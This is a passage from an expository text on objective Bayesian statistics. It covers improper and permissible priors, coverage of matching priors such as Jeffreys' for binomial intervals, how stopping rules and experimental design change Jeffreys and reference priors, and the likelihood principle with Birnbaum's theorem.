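Berger and colleagues call the second condition expected logarithmic convergence. A normal mean with a flat prior satisfies it. If the prior is truncated to the range from −L to L and the measurement has standard deviation 1, truncation affects only data within a few units of either end, and the average divergence is about 0.9/L nats, which goes to zero as L grows. They also prove that the flat prior is permissible for any parameter that only shifts the distribution of the data, provided the tails of that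 distribution fall off a little faster than 1/|t|. Taking logarithms gives a similar result for the prior 1/θ when θ only stretches the distribution. Checking the smallest sample that gives a proper posterior is enough, because the average divergence cannot increase as observations are added.

The second condition averages over unobserved data, which Berger and colleagues admit may seem odd to some Bayesians. They defend this by arguing that an objective prior should work well in repeated use with its model.

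Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026) give a stronger reason in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*. They prove that a strongly inconsistent posterior is, on average, at least a fixed distance from the posterior of every proper prior. In the tree example, the average posterior probability that θ is a child of x under any proper prior equals the average coverage, which is at most 1/3. The formal posterior from the flat prior always gives 2/3, so the two differ by at least 1/3 on average, and a standard inequality then puts the average divergence at 2/9 nats or more. The posteriors of proper priors, truncated or not, therefore cannot get arbitrarily close to the flat prior's posterior on average.

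Permissibility does not rule out every conflict. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié define a milder form, weak inconsistency, which is also impossible under a proper prior, and show that some permissible priors have it. They also show that convergence along one sequence of bounded ranges does not guarantee convergence along all of them, contrary to what Berger and colleagues suspected in 2009. Since the definition of permissibility requires convergence along only one sequence, a prior can be permissible even if it approximates some realistic choices of range badly.

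In their later survey of objective Bayesian inference and frequentism, Berger and colleagues drop the averaging and conclude that "if the formal posterior is proper, its use is justified". The flat prior in their earlier tree example meets that standard, which is a good reason to keep the stricter one.

### When the posterior is improper too

Even the weaker standard excludes some natural choices. Berger and colleagues consider a model in which each observation is equally likely to come from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ or from one with mean 0, both with variance 1. All the data could have come from the second distribution and so carry no information about θ. The likelihood therefore never falls below a positive constant, however far θ is from the data, so its integral under a flat prior is infinite and the posterior is improper. Jeffreys' prior rises from 0.5 at θ = 0 to about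 0.71 for large θ, so its posterior is improper too, which is very rare for Jeffreys' prior in models with one parameter.

Truncating the prior hides the difficulty without removing it, because the answer then depends mainly on a bound that the analyst chose for convenience. After a single observation of 3, the likelihood has a bump around θ = 3 above a floor of about 0.002. If the prior is flat from −100 to 100, the bump contains 53% of the posterior probability. If the prior is flat from −1,000 to 1,000, the bump contains 10%.

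With Haldane's prior for the coin, 1/(p(1 − p)), the posterior after n tosses without a head is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹/p, which has infinite area near zero. A proper approximation such as Beta(0.01, 0.01) puts about 93% of its probability within 0.001 of 0 or 1. After three tails, it gives 95% probability to values of p below 0.001 and a posterior mean of 0.003. With Beta(0.001, 0.001), the mean is ten times smaller, because the data rule out a coin that always lands heads but nearly everything else in the posterior comes from the prior.

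When both outcomes have appeared, Haldane's prior gives the posterior mean x/n, the same as the maximum likelihood estimate. Ghosh derives this prior by requiring the two estimates to agree closely. The result depends on the scale, because applying the same requirement to the log-odds gives Jeffreys' prior.

Improper posteriors can also go unnoticed. Suppose each of several groups has its own mean, and the means vary with an unknown variance τ². Analysts often use the prior 1/τ² by analogy with the usual prior for a variance, but here the likelihood stays positive at τ² = 0, so the posterior is improper. Bernardo recalled in the dialogue that some users had obtained "nice pictures of posterior distributions that do not exist" from simulation software. Lindley told him that he had known of the problem since the 1950s. Berger and colleagues warn that a vague proper prior close to 1/τ² is worse,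 because its posterior concentrates near zero almost regardless of the data, with no sign that anything is wrong. They recommend 1/τ instead.

### Why coverage favours Jeffreys' rule

An improper prior is connected to ordinary Bayesian analysis when its posterior is a limit of posteriors from proper priors. Coverage, the frequency with which an interval contains the true parameter value over repeated experiments, is a test from outside Bayesian analysis. A prior whose credible intervals have the stated coverage, exactly or approximately, is called a matching prior.

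In 1963, B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers studied one-sided intervals, such as those that place θ below a limit with 95% posterior probability. In a regular one-parameter model, the coverage under Jeffreys' prior differs from 95% by an amount that shrinks like 1/n. For any other smooth prior, the error generally shrinks only like 1/√n, so Jeffreys' prior is the only first-order matching prior.

Ghosh explains the result by starting with a normal mean with known variance. With a flat prior, the posterior for μ is normal around the data average x̄, with the same spread that x̄ has around μ. μ is less than 1.64 standard errors above x̄ exactly when x̄ is less than 1.64 standard errors below μ, so the posterior probability and the coverage are both 95%. Other regular models come close to this case on the scale where the Fisher information is constant. There, the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately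 normal with the same spread for every parameter value, so a flat prior on that scale, which is Jeffreys' prior, gives posterior probabilities that approximately match the coverage.

A prior that slopes on this scale shifts the posterior by an amount proportional to 1/n. The posterior's width is proportional to 1/√n, so the shift is about 1/√n of a standard deviation, and the one-sided coverage is off by a similar amount. For example, when an exponential rate λ is estimated from ten waiting times, Jeffreys' prior 1/λ gives limits with exactly the stated coverage. Under a flat prior on λ, 95% lower limits are right in 90.4% of experiments and 95% upper limits in 97.3%.

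These errors partly cancel in a two-sided interval. Together, the two limits form a 90% interval with 87.7% coverage. The errors cancel completely to order 1/√n, so two-sided coverage in large samples barely distinguishes one smooth prior from another. The argument for Jeffreys' prior therefore depends on requiring one-sided accuracy. Matching to the next order is not always possible. Ghosh shows that no prior achieves it for the correlation between two normal variables with known means and variances.

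Coverage also averages over all the data that the design could produce, so a matching prior can change with the stopping rule.

### Matching with nuisance parameters

With nuisance parameters, first-order matching no longer singles out one prior. The simplest case is that of orthogonal parameters, for which the off-diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix are zero. In 1989, Robert Tibshirani showed that the matching priors for θ are then

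√I₁₁ × any function of the nuisance parameters

where I₁₁ is the diagonal entry for θ. For a normal mean μ with unknown σ, √I₁₁ is 1/σ, so every smooth positive function of σ alone is a first-order matching prior. That includes both 1/σ and 1/σ², although the intervals from 1/σ² fell well short of their stated coverage with two measurements. An approximation for large samples cannot detect a failure that is serious only in small ones.

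If σ is the parameter of interest, the condition allows 1/σ times any function of μ and excludes 1/σ². The usual prior 1/σ therefore satisfies both conditions, and its intervals for each parameter have exact coverage for every sample size. It has this property in every model where one parameter shifts the distribution and another stretches it. Berger and colleagues note that, in general, different parameters of interest can require different matching priors, and a single prior that suits them all may not exist. The reference prior often matches, but it does not always match to higher order. Ghosh gives the mean of a gamma distribution with unknown shape as a counterexample.

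Some applied statisticians choose a matching prior so that they can use a credible interval as a test. *Improved Conditional Logistic Regression using Information in Concordant Pairs with Software* (2026) retains the hypothesis of no treatment effect if zero lies inside the credible region, so the region's coverage determines how often the test finds an effect when there is none. The method first removes the correlation between the treatment and the other variables. It can then use a matching prior for the treatment effect and an informative prior for the nuisance parameters.

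### Measured coverage for a coin

For the coin we can calculate coverage exactly, by adding up the probabilities of all head counts whose intervals contain the true p. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, did this for the central 95% interval under Jeffreys' prior and for the standard textbook interval, named after Abraham Wald. With p̂ as the observed proportion of heads, the Wald interval is

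p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Their formula for the Wald interval and their table of limits for the Jeffreys interval give these coverages:

| Tosses | True p | Wald | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 65.0% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 88.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 89.1% | 97.9% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 80.9% | 93.2% |
| 30 | 0.2 | 94.6% | 93.0% |
| 30 | 0.5 | 95.7% | 95.7% |

Neither method can achieve exactly 95% coverage for every p, because n tosses allow only n + 1 different intervals and the coverage jumps whenever p crosses the end of one. The jumps are much more damaging for the Wald interval, which shrinks to a single point when no heads appear. Larger samples do not reliably improve its coverage. With p = 0.005, Brown and colleagues found that its coverage was 94.5% for 591 tosses and 79.2% for 592. With p = 0.5, it was 95.1% for 17 tosses but 91.9% for 40. A companion paper, *Confidence intervals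 for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002), confirmed by theoretical approximation that the Wald interval's poor coverage is persistent.

For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend either the Jeffreys interval or one that Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, which performs very similarly. The Jeffreys interval's coverage also drops at some values of p. With ten tosses it falls to 87% at p = 0.218, just above the interval's upper limit when there are no heads, and with thirty tosses it falls to 89% at p = 0.081.

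Brown and colleagues were especially impressed that the average coverage of the Jeffreys interval is very close to 95% even in small samples. But their average weights all values of p equally, and with that weighting the central 95% interval from a flat prior would have average coverage of exactly 95% for every n. The same is true of any proper prior if the average is weighted by that prior. The results at individual values of p are therefore better evidence for the Jeffreys interval than the average.

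### A property of the prior or of the procedure?

Objective Bayesians treat good coverage as evidence for the prior. Bernardo and Ramón include good behaviour under repeated sampling among the requirements for an objective posterior. On this view, a prior meant as a shared standard for scientific communication will be used many times by people with different beliefs, so it should not systematically mislead them. In *Counterexamples that helped to shape the objective Bayesian philosophy*, Berger (2025) adds a theorem from decision theory that every admissible decision rule is the Bayes rule for some proper or improper prior. A rule is admissible if no other rule has an expected loss that is never higher and sometimes lower. Frequentists who want good rules therefore have a reason to look among Bayesian ones.

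Exact coverage for each parameter separately does not make a prior good for estimating them together, as one of Berger's own examples shows. For three or more normal means with known variances, a flat prior gives each mean an interval with exact coverage. But in 1960 Willard James and Charles Stein found an estimate with lower expected total squared error than the flat prior's posterior means, whatever the true means are.

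For a subjective Bayesian, a prior describes what someone believes, and coverage cannot make a belief more or less accurate. If the prior is proper, the intervals have the right coverage on average over the parameter values the analyst considers plausible. Someone tossing an ordinary coin has little reason to widen an interval to get the right coverage for a coin with p = 0.01. Bernardo himself interprets probability as personal belief and told Irony and Singpurwalla that he would not systematically bet according to reference posteriors. Good coverage may therefore be a reason to use a reference prior in a published report, but readers are not obliged to believe the posterior.

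Frequentists can accept the intervals and disregard the prior. In *Bayes, Reproducibility and the Quest for Truth*, Fraser, Bédard and colleagues ask what default priors can tell us about the true value of a parameter, and repeated sampling is the natural way to judge that. The coin example supports the view that coverage is a property of a procedure. When no heads appear, the central 95% interval from Jeffreys' posterior starts slightly above zero and excludes every smaller value of p, so Brown and colleagues reset its lower limit to zero. They also found that intervals made of the values with the highest posterior density have worse coverage than central intervals, even though both use the same prior and posterior.

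For a very small quantity that cannot be negative, the obvious prior is zero below zero and flat above it. The central credible interval then always excludes zero, so its coverage is zero when the true value is zero. *Classical and Bayesian statistical methods for low-level metrology* (2024) recommends letting the prior extend to negative values, which restores exact coverage for normal and Student t intervals. This prior makes sense as part of a procedure, but nobody could hold it as a belief about a quantity that cannot be negative.

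A prior can also have exact coverage without being permissible. Berger and colleagues give an example in which a parameter shifts a distribution with an extremely heavy tail. The flat prior has exact coverage, but when it is restricted to bounded ranges, the resulting posteriors do not approach its posterior in average divergence as the ranges grow. Good coverage therefore does not show that an improper prior can stand in for a realistic proper one. But if the posterior probability exceeds the coverage by a fixed margin for all data and all parameter values, as in the tree example, no proper prior comes close to justifying the posterior, so both objective and subjective Bayesians have reason to reject the improper prior.

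## How the design of the experiment enters the prior

Fisher information, missing information and coverage are all averages over the data an experiment could have produced, and the design determines what those data are. Tossing a coin twelve times can give any number of heads from 0 to 12, while tossing it until the third head can take any number of tosses from 3 upwards. Bayes' theorem uses only the probability of the observed result, but Jeffreys' rule and the reference prior also use the probabilities of results that did not occur, which differ between the two plans. *The likelihood principle and reference priors*, a section of a textbook on Bayesian statistics, points out that priors of this kind depend on the planned experiment "and so on intentions". The dependence on the stopping rule follows a simple formula.

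### Three heads in twelve tosses

Suppose a coin with probability p of heads lands heads three times in twelve tosses, and the third head comes on the last toss. If the experimenter planned twelve tosses, the probability of getting three heads is 220 p³(1 − p)⁹. If the plan was to stop at the third head, the probability of needing twelve tosses is 55 p³(1 − p)⁹. These expressions differ only by a constant factor, so the likelihood function for p is the same under both plans.

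The Fisher information is not. For twelve tosses it is 12/(p(1 − p)). Under the other plan, let N be the number of tosses. The log-likelihood is 3 log p + (N − 3) log(1 − p) plus a constant, and minus its second derivative is

3/p² + (N − 3)/(1 − p)²

N averages 3/p, so N − 3 averages 3(1 − p)/p, and the information is

3/p² + 3/(p(1 − p)) = 3/(p²(1 − p))

At p = 0.25 both plans give information 64, because tossing until the third head also takes twelve tosses on average. At p = 0.1 it takes thirty tosses on average, and the information is 333, compared with 133 for the fixed twelve tosses. At p = 0.5 it takes six, and the information is 24, compared with 48. Taking the square root of the information for tossing until the third head gives the prior 1/(p√(1 − p)), up to a constant. Compared with Beta(1/2, 1/2), this prior puts more weight on small values of p, for which the experiment would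 run longer and give more information.

The missing-information argument leads to the same prior. Unlimited repetitions of either plan would reveal p exactly, but the plans differ in how fast they narrow the posterior. After k repetitions of the third-head plan, the posterior standard deviation is about p√((1 − p)/(3k)), so the data distinguish small values of p especially finely, and the reference prior puts more weight on those values.

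| | Planned twelve tosses | Planned to stop at the third head |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 1/(p√(1 − p)), improper |
| Posterior | Beta(3.5, 9.5) | Beta(3, 9.5) |
| Posterior mean | 0.269 | 0.240 |
| Central 95% interval | 0.076 to 0.529 | 0.057 to 0.500 |
| Posterior probability that p > 0.5 | 3.9% | 2.5% |

*Topic 1 Principles for statistical Inference*, notes for a problems class at the University of Bath, derives the same two posteriors. They differ only by half a head, because the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior adds half a head and half a tail to the counts, while the prior for stopping at the third head adds only half a tail.

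The prior for the third-head plan has infinite mass near p = 0, so its posterior would be improper if no heads appeared. Bernardo points out that this cannot happen, because the experiment does not end until the third head appears. Anyone who plans to wait for three heads implicitly assumes that they will come. Under the twelve-toss plan, every toss can land tails, but the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior still gives a proper posterior.

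The effect of the stopping rule grows when heads are scarce and fades when they are plentiful:

| Data | Mean and 95% interval, tosses fixed | Mean and 95% interval, heads fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 10 tosses | 0.136 (0.011 to 0.381) | 0.095 (0.003 to 0.322) |
| 3 heads in 12 tosses | 0.269 (0.076 to 0.529) | 0.240 (0.057 to 0.500) |
| 300 heads in 1,200 tosses | 0.2502 (0.226 to 0.275) | 0.2499 (0.226 to 0.275) |

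The two means are about 0.4 posterior standard deviations apart in the first row, 0.25 in the second and 0.025 in the third. The gap shrinks as the number of heads grows, not the number of tosses. With three heads in 1,200 tosses, the means are 0.0029 and 0.0025, so one is still about 17% higher than the other.

### The expected sample size

Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, give a formula that covers any stopping rule for independent observations from the same regular model, provided that the experiment is certain to end. The score for the whole experiment is the sum of the scores of the observations collected. The decision to continue may depend on past observations but not on the next one, so the next score still averages zero whatever has happened so far. The products of different scores therefore average zero too, and only the squares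 remain:

information in the experiment = E(N) × information in one observation

Here E(N) is the expected sample size, which can depend on the true parameter values. With q parameters, every entry of the information matrix gains the factor E(N), and the determinant gains E(N)^q. Jeffreys' rule takes the square root, so

sequential Jeffreys prior ∝ E(N)^(q/2) × fixed-sample Jeffreys prior

For the third-head plan, q is 1 and E(N) is 3/p. The extra factor is proportional to 1/√p, which agrees with the direct calculation.

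Reference priors that treat the parameters one at a time gain only a factor of √E(N), where E(N) is the expected sample size, however many parameters there are. Sun and Berger prove this for models with a diagonal information matrix, when E(N) and each diagonal entry are products of separate functions of each parameter. Keying Ye had derived the result in 1993 for the narrower case where E(N) depends only on the parameter of interest.

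Stopping rules can have much stronger effects than in the third-head example. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) mentions the plan of tossing until three heads come up in a row, which also makes Jeffreys' prior improper. The expected number of tosses is then 1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³, or 1,110 if p is 0.1, and the prior grows like 1/p² near zero. If the coin gives nine tails and then three heads, an experimenter who had planned twelve tosses, one who was waiting for the third head and one who was waiting for three in a row would all stop after the twelfth toss. Their posterior means for p would be 0.269, 0.240 and 0.181, respectively.

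The lower estimates make some sense from a frequentist point of view, because an experiment that always ends on a head tends to overstate how often the coin lands heads. If p is 0.25 and tossing stops at the third head, the observed proportion of heads averages about 0.32. Bunouf and Lecoutre (2006), in *Bayesian priors in sequential binomial design*, derive Jeffreys priors for general stopping rules in coin tossing. They show that the resulting correction to the posterior is proportional to the bias that the stopping rule causes in the maximum likelihood estimate.

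### A drifting signal and a normal sample

The same formula applies when data arrive continuously. Suppose a signal starts at zero and drifts at an unknown rate θ, with random fluctuations whose variance is 1 per unit of time. Mathematicians call this Brownian motion with drift. If the experimenter watches for a fixed time, Jeffreys' prior for θ is flat. If the experiment ends when the signal first reaches 1 or −1, Sun and Berger's formula for the expected duration reduces to tanh(θ)/θ, so the prior becomes

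√(tanh(θ)/θ)

This function is 1 at θ = 0, about 0.45 at θ = 5, and falls like 1/√|θ| for strong drifts, which end the experiment early. Suppose the signal is at 1 after 0.25 units of time. If the experimenter had planned to stop at that time, the posterior for θ would be normal with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. If the experiment instead ended because the signal reached the barrier, the posterior mean would be about 3.5.

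In 1988 Lawrence Brown showed that the flat prior's estimate, the final position divided by the time taken, is inadmissible in the barrier experiment under squared-error loss. He suggested priors that fall like 1/|θ|. The design-dependent prior also falls, but more slowly. Sun and Berger reply that admissibility depends heavily on the loss function and that a weighted squared error may suit this problem better. They call their prior only "likely admissible" for a suitable weight, so the question remains open.

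With two parameters, Jeffreys' rule and the reference prior respond differently to the same stopping rule. Sun and Berger consider normal measurements with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an experimenter who takes more of them when they scatter more widely. Sampling stops once the sample size exceeds a chosen constant times the observed spread. In large samples, the expected sample size is then proportional to σ. Jeffreys' prior gains a factor of σ and the reference prior a factor of √σ:

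| Prior on μ and σ | Fixed sample size | Sample size grows with σ |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys' rule | 1/σ² | 1/σ |
| Reference prior for μ or σ | 1/σ | 1/√σ |

If the experiment ends after n measurements, the new prior 1/√σ gives μ a Student t posterior with n − 1.5 degrees of freedom, compared with n − 1 under 1/σ. The usual prior 1/σ appears twice in the table, derived by different rules for different designs, so a reader cannot tell from a prior's formula which experiment it was meant for.

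### Coverage under the stopping rule

Jeffreys' prior is attractive partly because its one-sided limits have accurate coverage. If the stopping rule changes the prior, we would therefore expect the changed prior to have better coverage under that rule. Sun and Berger checked this for experiments that continue until the r-th head. The table compares 95% limits under the fixed-toss prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), and the sequential prior, 1/(p√(1 − p)). p should fall below the lower limit in 5% of experiments and below the upper limit in 95%.

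| r | True p | Lower limit above p: fixed-toss prior | Lower limit above p: sequential prior | Upper limit above p: fixed-toss prior | Upper limit above p: sequential prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 11.4% | 5.2% | 97.4% | 95.1% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 7.5% | 4.7% | 96.4% | 95.0% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.2% | 96.9% | 95.4% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 6.2% | 5.1% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 30 | 0.9 | 4.3% | 4.4% | 93.7% | 94.1% |

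The sequential prior does much better when p is small and the experiment stops after a few heads. At p = 0.9, the two priors perform about equally well. With r = 2 and p = 0.9, the lower limits from both priors almost never exceed p, because nearly all the experiments end after two or three tosses, which leaves few different results.

For a family of two-parameter models that includes the normal, Sun and Berger also identify the only prior that matches coverage jointly for suitably standardised versions of both parameters, up to an error inversely proportional to the sample size. In the experiment whose sample size grows with σ, this matching prior is 1/√σ, the same as the sequential reference prior. They also find a matching prior for a sequential test of a specified mean and variance, but they cannot say whether it is a reference prior, because the expected sample size does not split into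 a separate factor for each parameter.

These priors take more work to use than the fixed-sample ones because there is often no formula for E(N), and estimating it can take thousands of simulated experiments for each candidate value of the parameters. Sun and Berger show that when the prior contains E(N) itself, as Jeffreys' prior does with two parameters, one simulated experiment per candidate is enough. For reference priors, they suggest replacing √E(N) with the average of √N, which allows the same shortcut. In the coin example, this approximation gave nearly the same coverage as the exact prior.

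### Cut-offs that never came into play

The limits of the measurements can affect the prior as well. Suppose an engineer tests lamps whose lifetimes are exponential with failure rate λ, and ends the test after a time c. A lamp that is still burning then has a censored lifetime: the engineer knows only that it exceeds c. Makalic and Schmidt (2021), in *Minimum Message Length Inference of the Exponential Distribution with Type I Censoring*, give the Fisher information for the mean lifetime in such a test. In terms of the rate, the information from n lamps is n(1 − e^(−λc))/λ², so Jeffreys' prior is

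√(1 − e^(−λc))/λ

A lamp fails before the cut-off with probability 1 − e^(−λc). If λc is large, nearly every lamp fails before the cut-off, and the prior is close to 1/λ, the prior for uncensored waiting times. If λc is small, the prior is close to a multiple of 1/√λ, the prior for a Poisson count, because the data are then little more than a count of a few failures.

The cut-off affects the prior even if every lamp fails before it. Suppose three lamps last 200, 500 and 800 hours. The likelihood is the same whether the engineer planned to wait for every lamp to fail or to stop at 1,000 hours, but the posterior mean of λ is 2.00 failures per thousand hours without the cut-off and about 2.12 with it. The extra factor also helps when all the lamps survive to the cut-off, because the prior for the censored test then gives a proper posterior, while the prior 1/λ gives an improper one.

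If the test ends after a fixed number of failures instead, the prior goes back to 1/λ. Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications*, find the same contrast for a wide family of lifetime distributions, including the Weibull and the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the lifetime has a location μ and a spread σ. With complete data or a fixed number of failures, Jeffreys' rule gives 1/σ², and multiplying the separate one-parameter priors gives 1/σ. With a time limit, each of these is multiplied by a function of the expected fraction of units that fail before the limit. Most industrial life tests have a time limit, and therefore the more complicated prior, because engineers have to keep to schedules.

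Tian and colleagues recommend the product of the one-parameter priors for tests with a time limit, and regard its dependence on that limit as an advantage. One of their data sets contains six fractured bearing cages and 1,697 that had not failed. With so few failures, the likelihood is very spread out, and a prior that is flat in the logarithms of the lifetime and the spread can leave noticeable posterior probability on absurd values. The product prior drops almost to zero at parameter values that would have given the test a negligible chance of producing even one failure. However, where it drops depends on the length of the test, not on engineering knowledge about bearings.

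Laboratories that test the same kind of lamp with different cut-offs therefore start from different priors for the same failure rate, which causes trouble when someone pools their data.

### Doses and study sizes

In a dose-response trial, the design includes the choice of doses. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of a response are α + β × dose. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Constructing Sparsity-inducing Priors* (2010) gives Jeffreys' prior for this type of model as

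√det(XᵀVX)

where X contains the settings for each subject, here a 1 and the dose, and V is a diagonal matrix with the entries p(1 − p), p being the subject's chance of responding.

The formula is easier to interpret for a trial with only two doses. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances of a response at those doses. The determinant is then proportional to p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂), and changing variables from α and β to p₁ and p₂ gives an independent Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior for each. This is the same prior as for two separate coins, and the assumed curve determines the prior for every other dose. If the tested doses are 1 and 3 units, the prior gives a 71% probability that the chance of a response at 2 units is between 10% and 90%. If the tested doses are 2 and 3 units, that probability is 59%.

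The prior for α and β changes with the doses the experimenter chooses, even though α and β describe how patients respond to the drug. The doses also enter the likelihood, so this is not a case of one likelihood leading to two posteriors.

Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, use the same prior as a penalty by multiplying the likelihood by it and maximizing the product. Ordinary maximum likelihood gives infinite estimates if, for example, nobody responds at the low dose and everybody responds at the high one. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the penalty keeps the estimates finite and pulls the fitted probabilities for the observations towards one another. Researchers in many applied fields increasingly use such methods, so some analyses that nobody describes as Bayesian may already use a design-dependent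 prior.

Meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, provides a case in which the size of each study affects the prior. A common model assumes that the true effects vary between studies with standard deviation τ, and that each study estimates its own effect with a known standard error. If all the standard errors equal s, the one-parameter Jeffreys prior for τ is

τ/(s² + τ²)

This density peaks at τ = s. If every study had four times as many participants, s would be half as large, and so would the value of τ at which the prior peaks. The number of studies has no effect. *Meta-analysis with Jeffreys priors* therefore plots the priors for τ separately for each of four meta-analyses.

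### When the design makes no difference

When the number of independent observations from the same model is fixed, E(N) is the same for all parameter values, so it drops out of the prior. The same holds if a lottery or a budget unrelated to the observations determines the sample size.

With dependent observations, even a fixed sample size can matter. A simple example is a time series in which each value equals ρ times the previous one plus independent standard normal noise. If the series has settled into its long-run pattern before the first of n observations, the Fisher information for ρ is

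(n − 1)/(1 − ρ²) + 2ρ²/(1 − ρ²)²

The first term comes from the steps between successive values and grows with n. The second comes from the starting value, whose variance also depends on ρ, and does not grow with n. Jeffreys' prior is 7.1 times as high at ρ = 0.9 as at ρ = 0 for two observations, 3.2 times for ten and 2.4 times for a hundred.

The other main exception concerns parameters that only shift or only stretch the data. Bernardo's proof that a shift parameter has a flat reference prior assumes only one thing about the design, that changing the parameter shifts the distribution of all the data together. For a normal mean with known σ, a rule that stops when the last five measurements lie close together has this property, because it depends only on the differences between measurements. A rule that stops when the running total of the measurements reaches 1 does not, because that threshold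 stays fixed when the mean changes. The same reasoning explains the difference between the two kinds of lifetime test. If every lamp lasted twice as long, the time of the tenth failure would double, but a cut-off at 1,000 hours would not change.

The design also has no effect on the reference prior when the parameter has a finite list of possible values, because that prior is uniform for any experiment that can distinguish them. For the coin from the box of three known kinds, three heads in twelve tosses therefore give the same posterior under both plans.

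## The objection from the likelihood principle

The plan to toss twelve times and the plan to stop at the third head gave the same likelihood function but different posteriors under Jeffreys' rule. Many Bayesians object to this because they think the plan should no longer matter once the data have been collected. Their objection starts from two principles about when different results provide the same evidence.

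### Two principles about evidence

Let E stand for an experiment, including its possible data and their probabilities for each value of the parameter θ. Let Ev(E, x) stand for the evidence about θ from observing x in E. Wolpert, in *Statistical Inference*, leaves "evidence" undefined and states the likelihood principle as a condition for two results to provide the same evidence. Suppose that experiments E₁ and E₂ have the same unknown θ, and that for some positive constant c

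f₁(x₁ | θ) = c × f₂(x₂ | θ) for every θ

Under the likelihood principle, if result x₁ in experiment E₁ is c times as probable as result x₂ in experiment E₂, with the same c for every value of p, then Ev(E₁, x₁) = Ev(E₂, x₂), meaning that both results give the same evidence about p. Suppose p is a coin's probability of heads, and twelve tosses give three heads. Whatever p is, this result is four times as probable if the plan was to toss twelve times as it is if the plan was to stop at the third head, so c is 4 and the evidence about p is the same under both plans.

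According to the stopping rule principle, data collected under a stopping rule provide the same evidence as the same data from an experiment with a fixed sample size. This follows from the likelihood principle. Let sⱼ be the probability of stopping after j observations, given what they were. The probability of stopping after m observations with the data x₁, …, xₘ is then

(1 − s₁) … (1 − sₘ₋₁) sₘ × f(x₁ | θ) … f(xₘ | θ)

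The stopping rule contributes factors that depend on the data but not on θ, so they only multiply the likelihood function by a constant.

A Bayesian who uses the same prior for every experiment on θ obeys both principles, because constant factors in the likelihood cancel in Bayes' theorem. In one of Wolpert's examples, ten trials produce seven successes and three failures. With a flat prior, the probability that the success rate is at most 0.5 is 11.3%, whether the plan was to run ten trials or to stop at the third failure. Jeffreys' rule gives 10.2% for the first plan and 7.0% for the second, so an analyst with a 10% cutoff would reach opposite conclusions.

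### Birnbaum's theorem

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two principles that nearly all his colleagues accepted. One, the sufficiency principle, is that two results with the same value of a sufficient statistic provide the same evidence. A statistic is a summary of the data, and it is sufficient if, once we know its value, the probabilities of the remaining details do not depend on θ.

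The other, the conditionality principle, comes from an example by David Cox. In the version in *Learning Statistics From Counterexamples* (Berger, 2024), an employee receives a measuring instrument at random each day. Half the instruments have variance 1 and half have variance 3, and the employee knows which kind they received. The average variance is 2, but it would be odd to report 2 for a measurement from an instrument with variance 1. In general, if the experiment is chosen at random, the evidence comes only from the experiment that was performed.

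For the coin, the derivation uses an imaginary fair lottery between the twelve-toss plan and the third-head plan:

1. By conditionality, three heads in twelve tosses provide the same evidence with the lottery as without it. This holds for each plan.
2. In the combined experiment, give the results "twelve-toss plan, three heads" and "third-head plan, twelve tosses" a single label, and leave all other results as they are. Given the label, the probability that the twelve-toss plan produced it is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, whatever p is. The label is therefore part of a sufficient statistic.
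3. By sufficiency, the two results provide the same evidence in the combined experiment. By the first step, they also do so without the lottery.

The same construction works for any two results with proportional likelihoods, but statisticians still dispute the theorem. Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, argues that its usual statement omits a hypothesis. Once Evans adds it, sufficiency plays no part and the result depends on a known flaw in conditionality, which makes it "almost vacuous". In the 1970s James Durbin and John Kalbfleisch proposed revised principles that block the proof. Under these revisions, analysts who condition on the plan first can no longer merge the two results, and merging first loses the information about which plan to condition on.

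The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that no revision is necessary, because conditionality as it stands blocks the proof (*On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, 2013). Her critics reply that she has changed the principle. According to *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014), Birnbaum required the same inference with and without the lottery, and Mayo's version does not. *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem* (2017) also defends the proof and objects that Mayo defines sufficiency differently as well.

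Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026) return to the subject in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, with a verification in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Such a check can establish what follows from given definitions, but much of the dispute is about which definitions to adopt. The three steps above are valid if both principles apply to every experiment, including imaginary lotteries, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to restrict one of the principles.

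### The objection in five steps

The likelihood principle alone does not rule out design-dependent priors. It concerns what the data contribute, and two analysts could agree about that but start from different priors. The full objection needs further premises:

1. The likelihood function contains all the evidence that the data provide about p.
2. Two designs can give proportional likelihood functions.
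3. Jeffreys' rule and the reference prior can then give different posteriors.
4. Learning which design the experimenter chose provides no information about p, so prior knowledge is the same for both designs.
5. Posteriors should differ only if the evidence or the prior knowledge differs.

If all five claims are true, the rules allow something that is neither evidence nor prior knowledge to affect the conclusion. The second and third are mathematical facts, so a defender of the rules must reject one of the others or accept this result and argue that it does little harm.

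In his comment on Irony and Singpurwalla's dialogue with Bernardo, Lindley objects that two statisticians who know the same things about a parameter get different default priors if they will learn more about it from different kinds of data. He also complains that a fixed number of binary trials gets the same default prior whether the trials are coin tosses or the sexes of babies. The prior therefore leaves out what is known about coins and babies, even though it depends on the stopping rule.

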